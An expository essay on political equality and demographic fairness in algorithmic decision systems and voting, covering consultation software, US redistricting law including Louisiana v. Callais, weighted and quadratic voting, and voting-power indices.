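According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the literature on algorithmic fairness concerns tools that help allocate benefits and burdens. A bank can give one applicant a loan and refuse another, so it makes sense to compare approval rates across demographic groups. When a town council plans a bypass, every resident gets the same road, but the council can give residents an equal say in choosing it.

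The bank also learns later who repaid, and can use those records to measure its errors. The Encyclopedia points out that even this is harder than checking a present fact, such as whether the person holding a phone owns it. If a model gives someone a 70% chance of reoffending, that person's later behaviour can't show whether the figure was right, but the records of many people with the same score can. Nothing similar exists for the choice of route. A bad result from the north route might show that the residents chose badly, but not that the council had counted their votes unequally.

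There is a correct answer at an earlier stage, because the software either correctly identifies the route a resident wants or it doesn't. If it misreads 10% of group B's comments and 2% of group A's, it fails by both standards. Raising group A's error rate to 10% would equalise the error rates, but the software would still misread the comments of 30 people in group B, and the number misread in group A would rise from 14 to 70.

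The remedies can also conflict. A department that uses a model to pick out comments for officials to read in full could lower the cut-off score for a group whose comments the model keeps missing, but giving that group's votes extra weight would violate equal influence. The council can fix the length filter by counting short comments too, which doesn't require knowing anyone's ethnicity.

### Individual fairness and fairness for every subgroup

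Some fairness measures also compare individuals. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard called individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In simplified form:

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is how the system treats person x, and d(x, y) measures how much x and y differ in ways relevant to the task. The difference between how the system treats x and y can't be larger than d(x, y).

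A system can satisfy individual fairness and still give people unequal influence. Suppose the council thinks length is relevant because longer comments contain more argument, and it weights each comment by its number of words divided by 1,000. If d is the difference in length divided by 1,000, the system satisfies individual fairness exactly. Two comments of almost the same length get almost the same weight. But a resident who writes 1,000 words gets ten times the weight of one who writes 100.

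Equal influence would require d to be zero for every pair of participants, so that no difference between them could justify a difference in weight. Individual fairness lets the designer choose d, and a designer not already committed to political equality would have no particular reason to choose zero.

Auditors also check combinations of traits, because a system might treat women and group B each fairly overall, yet treat women in group B badly. This check might miss the length filter. People who write short comments don't form a demographic group, so the filter could include exactly half of every combination of sex, age and ethnicity.

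An auditor who checked every possible group of residents, including the group that wrote short comments, would catch the filter. The only ways to include the same share of every possible group are to include everyone or to include no one, so equal inclusion across every possible group comes close to equal influence. But the share of people who get their way can't be the same in every possible group unless everybody agrees, because the supporters of the winning route all get their way and the supporters of the other route don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by the philosopher Lily Hu that a risk score can't be calibrated for every possible group unless it is perfectly accurate. Unlike a test of equal influence, a subgroup audit therefore needs a list of the groups that matter.

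### Is political inequality just discrimination by another trait?

One could say the length filter discriminates against people who write briefly. Any unequal process treats people with some trait worse than others, even if that trait is only having drawn a losing ticket in a lottery.

Extending the word "discrimination" to cover any worse treatment of brief writers takes away most of its meaning. A magazine that only publishes long essays treats brief writers worse without wronging them. A council that filters out residents' short comments on a bypass does wrong them, because residents have a claim to an equal say in the decision. That claim is the ideal of political equality, and it would be just as strong if the council filtered comments by font size.

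James Lindley Wilson proposes, more narrowly, that political equality itself includes a ban on procedures that express demeaning judgments about some citizens. Wodak tests this proposal with Ecuador, where voting is compulsory from 18 to 65 but optional for people slightly under 18 or over 65. This seems acceptable in a way that a racial exemption doesn't. Wilson's ban could explain why, since the age rule isn't discriminatory. Wodak offers another explanation: everyone can pass through the same ages and so have equal influence over a whole life.

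The lottery is the better test because the two explanations disagree about it. It demeans no one in particular, so Wilson's ban doesn't apply, but the people who lose have less influence and never get their turn. Wodak adds that politicians who rig elections may not look down on anybody. A party that expects Black voters to support its opponents may reduce Black turnout just to stay in office. This is undemocratic because the party is trying to keep power by reducing other people's influence.

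A length filter would probably exclude some groups more than others, because people differ in how much free time they have and how easily they write. Residents could then complain about demographic unfairness as well as unequal influence. If an engineer responded by adding short comments from the worst-affected group until the inclusion rates matched, that would resolve only the demographic complaint.

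### Does demographic injustice cause most political inequality?

A critic could instead accept that the ideals are distinct but doubt that this matters much in practice. If discrimination is the main reason some people have less political influence, fighting discrimination may be the best way to achieve political equality.

*A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) describes how this could happen at a hypothetical social media company whose model shows people the job adverts they are most likely to click on. Women on the site click more often on adverts for short-term service and administrative jobs, which pay less than the jobs men click on. The model learns this pattern and shows women adverts for worse-paid jobs, and their clicks become new training data. Over time, lower pay and worse access to services such as healthcare could lead women to vote less and spend less time on politics,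 and local decisions would go against their interests.

Simons and Frankel therefore want governments to use political equality as the guiding principle for regulating such systems. They first define political equality narrowly, as equal treatment in the allocation of political power, then follow the political theorist Danielle Allen in extending it to social and economic conditions that keep people from taking part as equals. They contrast anti-classification, the principle in discrimination law that forbids decision-makers to use protected traits, with anti-subordination, which forbids practices that keep one group under another's power. The company's engineers might find that the best way to narrow the gap in job adverts is to give the model each user's gender, which anti-classification rules out. Simons and Frankel would allow it because they put anti-subordination first.

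They propose "positive equality duties", which would require organisations to take reasonable steps to consider how best to advance equality between groups. Large mortgage lenders and technology companies might have to assess how each major system affects equality and send the results to a regulator. The duties would be stricter where a system controls something people need in order to live as equal citizens, so a mortgage lender would have heavier obligations than a website that recommends home furnishings.

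A review of Simons's book *Algorithms for the People* in the Boston Review (2024) describes a similar plan for an AI Equality Act. The reviewer praises the book but thinks Simons sometimes blames algorithms for problems that predate them. For example, he contrasts a Pennsylvania child-protection tool with an empathetic caseworker, although scholars have documented serious injustices by human caseworkers. The same caution applies to citizen consultations, since officials who skim letters may also give some people less say than others.

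This use of "political equality" is much broader than equal influence. A job advert isn't a collective decision, so nobody has a share of influence over it for the company to equalise. Positive equality duties are also asymmetrical, because they justify helping women as a disadvantaged group but not helping men. Equal influence is symmetrical, so it wouldn't let a council count women's comments twice to make up for lower pay. Simons and Frankel also say there is no settled answer to when an inequality threatens political equality, so citizens have to keep arguing about it. The test for equal influence can turn on a question of fact, such as whether software ignored the short comments.

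Simons and Frankel offer a plausible mechanism for the causal claim, but they don't estimate how much political inequality it explains. Turnout figures suggest the connection isn't simple. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) noted that Black Americans now vote at similar rates to the rest of the electorate, and voted at higher rates than white Americans in two of the last five presidential elections. Turnout is only one form of influence, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that economic disadvantage reliably keeps a group from voting.

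Even if the causal claim were right, the two tests would still differ. The advertising company could remove every gap between men and women, and the council's software would still leave out 500 people. The causal claim matters more for deciding what to fix first. A council can make sure its consultation software counts everyone who responds, but it can't correct the local job market by redesigning that software.

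### Two complaints in US election law

American courts deal separately with complaints about unequal districts and complaints about racial vote dilution.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) concerned the size of Alabama's legislative districts. The state constitution required the legislature to redraw them every ten years, but the existing districts still reflected the 1900 census. By 1960 the population had grown from 1.8 million to 3.2 million, with almost all the growth in urban counties. Jefferson County, with more than 600,000 people, and Lowndes County, with about 15,000, each elected one state senator. That ratio of about 41 to 1 was the largest in the senate, and the largest in the lower house was about 16 to 1.

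The Court held that districts must have equal populations as nearly as practicable, and that history or the interests of economic or other groups can't alone justify a departure. The voters who sued could prove their case with census figures, without belonging to a protected group or showing that anyone had meant to harm them. The Court did call unequal weighting by place of residence discriminatory. But living in Jefferson County mattered only because the state gave its residents a smaller share of the legislature, so the Court's description doesn't show that political inequality is discrimination by another trait.

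Drawing districts with equal populations doesn't prevent racial vote dilution, in which a state draws its map so that a racial minority's votes rarely elect anyone. In her dissent in *Callais*, Justice Elena Kagan imagines a state with six districts. One is a circle in the middle whose population is 90% Black, and the other five are 90% white. Black residents mostly vote for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature then cuts the circle into six slices and puts one in each new district. If the old districts had equal populations and the slices do too, every new district has the same population and is about 23% Black. Each vote still has the same numerical weight, but Black voters can no longer elect the one representative they used to choose.

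Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1982, addresses this complaint. It forbids voting rules that result in members of a racial group having less opportunity than other voters to elect representatives of their choice, although it gives no group a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. Under a 1986 decision, challengers had to show that:

- the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district;
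- its members tended to vote together;
- white voters usually voted as a bloc to defeat the minority's candidates; and
- the political process as a whole wasn't equally open to the minority.

*Callais* made such cases much harder to win. After a federal judge found that Louisiana's map probably violated section 2, the state drew a second majority-Black district. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the new map, six to three, as an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. A state now violates section 2 only if the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must draw an alternative map without using race as a criterion, and that map must achieve all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones. They must also show that party loyalty doesn't explain why Black and white residents vote differently.

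The *Callais* majority says it requires only a strong inference of intentional discrimination, not a finding. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that the decision reduces section 2 to the ban on purposeful vote dilution already in the Constitution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), Kagan thinks a racial motive will be nearly impossible to prove, because a state can say it drew the map to help a party. Simons and Frankel warned in 2022 that anti-classification might slowly destroy anti-subordination, and *Callais* is a large step in that direction.

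By mid-May 2026, some states had eliminated majority-minority districts for that year's congressional elections, the Congressional Research Service reported. *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia* (Rice, 2026) reported in August that a federal appeals court had told a lower court to reconsider a case that Black voters won in 2023. *The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) lists state voting rights acts among the few protections left. After the November midterms, *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) reported an election law scholar's view that the results may have softened the immediate impact of the *Callais* decision but not its long-term consequences.

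*Callais* left the equal-population rule unchanged. The majority describes how a legislature might draw a map by computer. The program must produce the right number of districts with nearly equal populations, and the legislature adds its own priorities, such as compact districts or an advantage for one party, only after that. In this description, equal population is a design constraint, and the legislature can trade off its other priorities.

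The two legal tests still leave a gap. Suppose the legislature in Kagan's example draws districts of equal size but splits the circle because its residents vote for Democrats, not because they are Black. The residents have lost the same ability to elect a representative, but the Supreme Court decided in 2019 that federal courts can't hear claims about partisan gerrymandering, so they have no remedy there.

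### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, also puts democracy and discrimination in separate articles. Article 10 requires states to take measures so that activities involving AI respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination, and to take measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. Article 5 requires states to try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and to try to protect people's fair access to public debate, their participation in it and their ability to form opinions freely.

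If the bypass town were in a country that had joined the convention, the ban on discrimination in Article 10 would probably give little help to the 500 residents whose comments the software ignored, because it included comments from half of each ethnic group. Article 5 suits their complaint better because it protects individuals' participation, whatever group they belong to. But it requires fair access and participation, not equal weight for each contribution. A government could argue that it complied because everyone was free to send a comment. The residents would have to persuade a court or regulator that participation isn't fair when software discards what people say.

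## Arguments for giving some people more influence

A government could comply with the Council of Europe's convention and still deliberately count some people's contributions more than others'. There are four serious arguments for doing so. Three are that some people have more at stake in a decision, care more about it, or know more about it. The fourth is that people have a claim to enough influence, which may not mean an equal share. If any of these arguments succeeds, equal influence can't be required of every system for making collective decisions.

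### More say for people with more at stake

Harry Brighouse defended equal availability of influence in 1996, but *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), which he wrote with the economist Marc Fleurbaey, argues that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to how well their life goes, not how much money is involved or how strongly they feel. On this view, equal votes suit a national election only because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it.

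One argument for the principle appeals to autonomy, or control over one's own life. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate it with three voters and three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different voter, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. If votes are equal, every proposal fails by two to one, so nobody gets their way on the matter that affects them most. All three pass if votes are weighted in proportion to stakes.

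Another argument is that weighted votes lead to better decisions. For a choice between options x and y, Brighouse and Fleurbaey give person i a vote with the weight

w_i = |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|

I_i(x) is how well person i's interests fare under option x, and the function f can make a gain count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f wins. Because this rule ranks options by their totals, it can't produce cycles, as majority rule can.

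Suppose a town of 1,000 households is deciding whether to open a residential street to through traffic. Each of the 50 households on the street would lose 40 points of well-being to noise and fumes, and each of the other 950 would gain 1 point from shorter journeys. With one vote per household, the proposal passes by 950 to 50, although the street's households would lose 2,000 points in total and the others would gain only 950. If f leaves the points unchanged, each household's vote is weighted by the number of points it would gain or lose, and the proposal fails by 2,000 to 950.

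The town still needs to vote, because the size of a household's stake doesn't show whether it would gain or lose from the road. If 14 of the households on the street ran shops that would gain as much from passing trade as their neighbours would lose, the town would approve the road by 1,510 to 1,440.

But somebody has to choose the figure of 40. If the whole street opposes the road and everyone else supports it, the sides balance when a household on the street has 19 times the stake of a household elsewhere. An official who sets the ratio therefore in effect decides the matter before the vote, since the road is approved at 15 and rejected at 25. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to use a theory of social justice to measure stakes, but people who disagree about the road may well disagree about justice too.

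Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that the principle is a general guide that doesn't always need exact numbers. Every election already gives some people a weight of zero. For example, a town doesn't let outsiders choose its council. This answer works better for deciding who gets a vote than for deciding how many votes each person gets. Most people could agree that households in another county have no stake in the street, but they couldn't use such rough agreement to determine whether the ratio is above or below 19.

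Weighting by stakes might also favour the rich, who have property and investments in many places. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money isn't the same as a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it. A few poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life could therefore outweigh a billionaire. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would still have more influence in total. In 2014, the political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca proposed preventing this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them.

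### More say for people who care more

Quadratic voting, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed in the 2010s, can also give everyone a budget of credits to divide among issues. Casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so each extra vote requires more credits than the one before.

| Votes on one issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
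| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |

Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue, five on each of four issues, or one on each of 100 issues.

Charging n² credits for n votes makes votes proportional to how much people care. Suppose each vote on an issue is worth v credits to a voter. Casting n votes leaves the voter better off by vn − n², which is highest when n = v/2, so a voter who cares twice as much casts twice as many votes. If each vote took one credit instead, people would do best to spend all their credits on the issue they cared about most. The calculation assumes that voters have other uses for their credits and all think a vote is equally likely to change the result.

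Brighouse and Fleurbaey wouldn't give anyone extra power just for feeling strongly, since people can feel strongly about things that barely affect them. But quadratic voting doesn't need an official to measure stakes, and it discourages exaggeration because casting extra votes on one issue leaves a voter fewer credits for others.

If people buy credits with money, their votes depend on their wealth as well as on how much they care. At a dollar per credit, someone who spends $10,000 gets 100 votes and someone who spends $25 gets five, even if the $25 is the bigger sacrifice. Because the total cost is the square of the number of votes, a 400-to-1 gap in spending still produces a 20-to-1 gap in votes. The organisers could share the revenue equally among all voters, but this would compensate poorer voters with money rather than influence.

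Giving everyone the same number of free credits solves this problem. It also preserves anonymity, unlike giving residents of one street heavier votes. It fits the ideal behind *equality of power and fair public decision making* that each person's opinion should have equal weight.

Equal budgets can still leave people with unequal influence on a particular issue. Suppose a tenant depends on the council for housing, a clinic, school meals and a bus lane, while a homeowner cares only about the parking spaces that the bus lane would replace. If the tenant divides 100 credits equally among the four issues, the homeowner can cast ten votes on the bus lane to the tenant's five, even if the tenant has more to lose. The tenant could match the homeowner by spending every credit on the bus lane, but would then have no say on the other three issues, while the homeowner gives up nothing they care about.

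The size of the budget also matters. In the vote on the road, if each household on the street spent all of its 100 credits and every other household cast one vote, the road would win by 950 to 500.

### More say for people who know more

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill supported giving almost every adult a vote. But most voters would then be manual labourers, and he saw a danger of "too low a standard of political intelligence". He also feared that the largest class could pass whatever laws it liked without having to persuade anyone else. He therefore proposed plural voting, in which educated people would have more than one vote.

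Estlund accepts in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) that a well-educated population would govern itself better than a badly educated one. But it doesn't follow that the educated part would govern better than the rest. Graduates may come disproportionately from one race or class, and that group's biases could cancel out the benefits of education.

A state could respond by giving extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matched the population by race, class and gender. Someone could still suspect that the sample contained too many racists, which would be hard to check, or that it had some distorting trait nobody had thought of. For example, Estlund imagines that highly educated people might be more sexually frustrated and so vote for puritanical laws.

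These suspicions matter because Estlund thinks political authority must rest on claims that no reasonable citizen could reject. A person who suspects educated voters of a hidden bias may be mistaken, but the suspicion isn't unreasonable given the history of arrangements that favoured some citizens over others. Estlund thinks that is enough to defeat Mill's argument.

A defender of Mill could reply that this standard makes it too easy to veto a proposal. It might even rule out denying children the vote, which also relies on comparing people's competence, and Estlund acknowledges this difficulty. Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that the cases differ because most children become competent at similar ages, so an age limit stigmatises nobody, whereas publicly ranking adults by moral competence would hurt those with low ranks. They would therefore treat everyone above a threshold of competence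 equally. They also point out that technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. For example, a traffic engineer may know which junction will jam without knowing how much noise a family should have to put up with.

Although Estlund rejects extra votes for educated people, "Political Quality" defends some unequal influence for the sake of better decisions. Estlund compares a debate in which one side speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 with a debate in which each side gets two minutes. The unequal debate would probably teach the audience more. But the organisers could stop both sides at 50 minutes, so the example supports inequality only where equality would greatly reduce the amount of debate.

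Estlund thinks political donations may be such a case and proposes a voucher scheme that, like quadratic voting, charges more for each additional unit. In his example, a city has 200,000 voters who each contribute $5 to election campaigns. Voters may then buy vouchers worth $50 each to a campaign. The first costs $50, and each one after that costs 75% more than the last, so the fifth costs $468.95. The surplus pays for a free voucher for everyone who buys none. If 1% of voters buy one voucher, 1% buy two, and so on up to five, each free voucher is worth about $14.

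| | Equal contributions | With vouchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest contribution | $5 | $19 |
| Largest contribution | $5 | $255 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $5,128,560 |

Everyone contributes more than before, and the voucher scheme doesn't assume that any voter is wiser than another. But those who spend $1,027.55 on five vouchers contribute about 13 times as much as those who buy none. Estlund admits that nobody knows how much extra debate would make up for a given amount of inequality. Dworkin doubted that the extra advertising in American campaigns told voters anything new. Estlund replies that repetition helps people learn, but if Dworkin is right, the scheme sells influence while teaching voters little.

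### Enough say instead of an equal say

In *Having Enough of a Say* (2025), Andreas Bengtson and Lasse Nielsen defend political sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough of a say. A society where nobody has a vote is perfectly equal, but its members don't have enough say.

Egalitarians could answer that people should have votes and that those votes should be equal. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that this answer uses the idea of a minimum, which comes from sufficiency. Perhaps it does, but that is no reason to give up equal votes, since a designer can require both a minimum and equality.

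Bengtson and Nielsen argue that sufficiency also supports one person, one vote, though it might seem to allow extra votes for experts as long as everyone else has some. They think influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much other people have. A person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has any, but has less power than everyone else if they all have two. If two people use weighted votes to divide a cake, the one with more votes decides everything, whether the other has 49% of the votes or 1%. Bengtson and Nielsen conclude that people with less say than others don't have enough.

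The cake example works because there are only two voters. If one person among five million gets a second vote, that person gains no control and the others lose almost nothing. Bengtson and Nielsen argue that if the extra vote still leaves the others with enough influence, it is too small to create an inequality that matters. Egalitarians can object that the person has no claim to a second vote, however little difference it makes.

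If Bengtson and Nielsen are right about positional goods, sufficiency is another argument for equal votes and does not permit unequal ones.

### What each view would let an AI designer do

Suppose the town uses software to analyse residents' comments on the road. If people with more at stake should have more influence, the software could give more weight to comments from the affected street, provided the council published the weights and its reasons in advance. The council shouldn't use a language model to estimate stakes from how upset a comment sounds, because how strongly people feel is not the same as how much they have at stake. Since so much depends on the weights, it would be better to report the street's comments separately. Councillors could then see that, say, 45 of the 50 households on the street objected, and decide how much that should matter.

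To use quadratic voting, the council would have to list several issues and let residents divide credits among them. Software that treats long or repeated comments as a sign of intensity can't replace this, because people who write more don't give up any say on other issues. The council would also have to prevent people from opening several accounts, because one account can cast only ten votes on an issue with 100 credits, while 100 accounts that spend one credit each can cast 100.

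Estlund's objection to Mill counts against giving a traffic engineer's comment extra weight when the software measures support for the road. It also counts against using a model to weight comments by the quality of their arguments. Residents could reasonably suspect the model of favouring educated prose. But the software could pass the engineer's traffic estimates to officials in full, or show them to residents before they respond. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider this kind of influence legitimate because experts have to persuade others, who make up their own minds.

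Sufficiency would require a minimum for everyone, such as a summary that includes every distinct reason residents give. Whether some comments could then get more attention depends on what is scarce. A summary can quote an engineer at length without making a resident's point about noise less useful to an official. But if the official will read only ten comments in full, each expert comment chosen leaves one fewer place for residents.

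## Equal influence in voting theory: anonymity and voting power

Anyone who wants to give people equal or deliberately unequal influence needs a way to tell how much influence a procedure gives each person. Voting theorists use a condition called anonymity, which a rule either meets or fails, and a measure called voting power.

### Anonymity and May's theorem

Let P_1, …, P_n be the inputs of n participants and let f be the aggregation rule that turns them into a result. The rule is anonymous if

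f(P_1, …, P_n) = f(P_σ(1), …, P_σ(n))

for every set of inputs and every permutation σ, meaning every way of reshuffling the inputs among the participants. In an anonymous vote, the result depends on how many ballots of each kind there are, not on who cast them.

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only voting rule for two options that satisfies anonymity and two other conditions. Each voter supports A, supports B or abstains, and the result is A, B or a tie.

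- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, and a tie stays a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is winning or tied and one voter moves towards A while nobody else changes, A wins. The same holds for B.

The proof is short:

1. By anonymity, only the totals matter.
2. If A and B have the same number of votes and every voter switches sides, the totals don't change, so the result can't change either. But neutrality requires it to switch. Only a tie satisfies both requirements.
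3. If A has more votes than B, imagine that A's surplus supporters abstain. The result is then a tie. Let them return one at a time. The first breaks the tie in A's favour, and each of the others keeps A ahead, so A wins.

If any one condition is dropped, other rules satisfy the rest. Weighted votes violate anonymity. A two-thirds requirement for change violates neutrality because it favours the status quo. A rule that always declares a tie violates positive responsiveness.

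Anonymity also excludes some rules that look fair. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, in *Equitable Voting Rules*, discuss elections in which voters choose representatives, who then choose a policy. In this adaptation of their example, nine voters live in three districts:

| | Voters 1–3 | Voters 4–6 | Voters 7–9 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original votes | A, A, B | A, A, B | B, B, B | A wins two districts |
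| After voters 5 and 9 swap views | A, A, B | A, B, B | B, B, A | B wins two districts |

The swap changes the result, so the rule isn't anonymous, even though every voter has the same role in it. Bartholdi and colleagues propose a weaker condition that covers such cases. They call a rule equitable if, for any two voters, some reshuffling of the whole electorate puts the first in the second's place and leaves the result unchanged however people vote.

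An equitable rule can let a very small minority win. In the example above, Policy A won with four of nine votes. If three districts form a region, three regions form a province, and so on for ten levels, 1,024 well-placed voters can defeat the other 58,025, about 98% of the electorate, even though everyone has an equal role.

### A system that ignores everyone

A council that throws away every comment satisfies anonymity, since reshuffling the comments changes nothing. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, make this point about AI systems. They describe a system as a function f(X, P_1, …, P_n), where X is a request and each P_i is what one stakeholder wants from the answers. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find a university course, and the stakeholders are education authorities, parents' associations and eight institutions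 that each want a prominent mention. If the chatbot ignores them all, then

f(X, P_1, …, P_n) = f(X)

and it treats them equally. Bachmann and colleagues say that AI systems often do ignore such input or have no way of receiving it. They also doubt that anonymity is always desirable, because a system may affect some people more than others.

They turn instead to participation, the condition that nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent:

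f(X, P_1, …, P_n) ⪰_i f(X, P_1, …, P_(i−1), P_(i+1), …, P_n)

Here ⪰_i means that person i likes the first result at least as much as the second. Some voting rules violate this condition. An AI system could also violate it if its developer used people's stated preferences to pursue other goals at their expense.

Bachmann and colleagues call participation only a first step towards guaranteeing everyone a meaningful impact, and it is a small step. Even a system that ignores everyone satisfies participation, because speaking up can't make the result worse if it never changes the result.

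Unanimity requires that a system not choose a result if everybody prefers another possible result. A system that ignores everyone will sometimes violate unanimity, and a dictatorship satisfies it but isn't anonymous, so anonymity and unanimity together exclude both systems. They still allow a council to keep a street open to cars unless all 1,000 residents want it closed, which gives residents equal influence but very little of it. May's positive responsiveness excludes the council's rule because it requires that any voter be able to break a tie.

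Bachmann and colleagues also consider a majority version of unanimity, under which the system may not choose a result if a majority prefers another possible one. With three or more options, every choice can break this rule, as happens when majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

### The Penrose-Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose proposed the standard measure of voting power in 1946, and John Banzhaf developed it in the 1960s. It applies to yes-or-no votes. A voter is decisive if changing that person's vote, while everyone else's stays the same, would change the result. With n voters, person i's power is

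β_i = (combinations of the others' votes in which i is decisive) / 2^(n−1)

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that whether a voter is decisive doesn't depend on how that voter voted. Counting the other voters' votes is therefore enough.

Consider a committee in which Ann has three votes and Bob and Cy have two each. A proposal needs four votes to pass. Cy's power is:

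| Others voting yes | Yes votes without Cy | Yes votes with Cy | Is Cy decisive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | No |
| Ann | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Ann and Bob | 5 | 7 | No |

Cy is decisive in two of the four combinations, so his power is 1/2, and Bob's is the same. Ann is also decisive in two of the four, when exactly one of the others votes yes. Her extra vote gives her no extra power, because any two members can pass a proposal and nobody can pass one alone.

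If Ann instead has four votes, Bob two and Cy one, and the threshold stays at four, Ann can pass any proposal by herself, and the other two can't pass one without her. She is decisive in all four combinations of the others' votes, while Bob and Cy are never decisive, so the powers are 1, 0 and 0. Bob has two votes on both committees but no power on the second.

The index β_i is also the probability that person i is decisive if everyone else decides by tossing a coin. Person i's chance of getting their way is then 1/2 + β_i/2, which corresponds to Brighouse's measure of available influence. In *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, Ingham (2021) works out the case of three people with one vote each. A proposal has a 3/4 chance of passing if a given person votes for it and a 1/4 chance if that person votes against it, so that person's power is the difference, 1/2.

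The coin tosses stand for ignorance of what people want, so the index measures only the power that the voting rule gives them. To show what this leaves out, Ingham describes a case in which armed racists wait outside a polling station and credibly threaten to beat up one voter after he votes. Nobody stops him from voting and officials will count his ballot, so he has as much voting power as anyone else, but he plainly isn't the social equal of people who can vote without fear.

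### Groups of different sizes

In many decisions, the citizens in each group vote, and a delegate then casts the group's vote in a council. A citizen's power is the chance of being decisive within the group multiplied by the delegate's power in the council.

In a group with an odd number of members, m, a citizen is decisive when the others split evenly. If they vote by tossing coins, the chance of this is approximately

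√(2/(πm))

That is about 8% in a group of 101 and 0.8% in a group of 10,001. Each member of a group 100 times as large has about a tenth of the power, not a hundredth, because the typical gap between the two sides grows only with the square root of the group's size.

Penrose concluded that citizens of different groups have equal power when the power of each group's delegate is proportional to the square root of the group's population. If a city has 100 times as many people as a town, its delegate should have ten times the power of the town's delegate. If the city's delegate had 100 times the power instead, each city resident would have ten times the power of a town resident.

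The rule is about power, and handing out votes in the same proportions may not produce it. For groups of 10,000, 40,000 and 90,000 people, the delegates' powers should be in the ratio 1:2:3. If they have one, two and three votes and a proposal needs four, their powers are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4. The largest group's delegate can block any proposal and needs only one ally to pass one. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh uses a council with this structure as an example in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*

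Penrose's result also depends on treating votes as independent coin tosses. People in the same place often vote alike, which makes an even split less likely. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) describes a different assumption, which other theorists have used to interpret the rival Shapley-Shubik index. Under this assumption, all voters have the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If this holds within each group, independently of the other groups, the chance of an even split is 1/m, so delegates should have power in proportion to population. Choosing between the two formulas requires knowing how similarly the members of a group vote. Districts of equal size, like those that *Reynolds v. Sims* required, largely avoid the problem because both formulas give every delegate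 the same power.

### Persistent minorities

Equal voting power doesn't prevent the same people from losing every time. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a country with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters. It holds regular referendums on white supremacy, each person has one vote, and everyone always votes along racial lines. The voting rule is anonymous and everyone has the same Penrose-Banzhaf index, but Black voters clearly have a complaint. Writers such as Brian Barry and Keith Dowding would say that these voters are unlucky, not less powerful, because having power is different from being likely to get what one wants.

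Thomas Christiano's theory can explain the complaint without relying on the claim that Black voters have less power. It rests on public equality, the principle that people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that giving each person an equal say achieves this when people disagree about justice. The same principle limits majorities, so a law that clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights has no authority, however many people voted for it.

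Christiano considers an assembly that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some weight, that weight should sometimes justify such a small wrong, but he thinks it never does. This is a reason to treat the core of political equality as a design constraint instead of trading it off against other goals.

White supremacy fails Christiano's test, but it's less clear that the test helps a group that keeps all its rights and loses every vote on roads and school budgets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, which Christiano co-wrote, lists persistent minorities as a worry for his kind of view, since constant defeat seems incompatible with public equality. Christiano also argues that equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes. A minority whose language depends on school policy might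 reply that it has much more at stake in that policy than the majority does.

Abizadeh argues that members of persistent minorities have less power. He starts from a flaw in the Penrose-Banzhaf index. When three people all vote yes, none of them is decisive, so none counts as having exercised any power, although together they caused the result. Abizadeh and Vetta give each voter partial credit. If one of the three had voted no, the proposal would still have passed by 2–1, and both remaining supporters would have been decisive. Each voter is decisive in two of the three such cases and so scores 2/3. A voter's power is the average of these scores across all the ways people might vote, weighted by how likely each is.

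On this view, people have more power when others tend to want what they want, even if they have no control over those others. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) concludes that political equality sometimes requires formally unequal procedures, such as federalism. To avoid having to compensate every unpopular party, Abizadeh defines persistent minorities by social position, such as race, language, class or region, rather than by opinion. This brings his version of political equality closer to demographic fairness.

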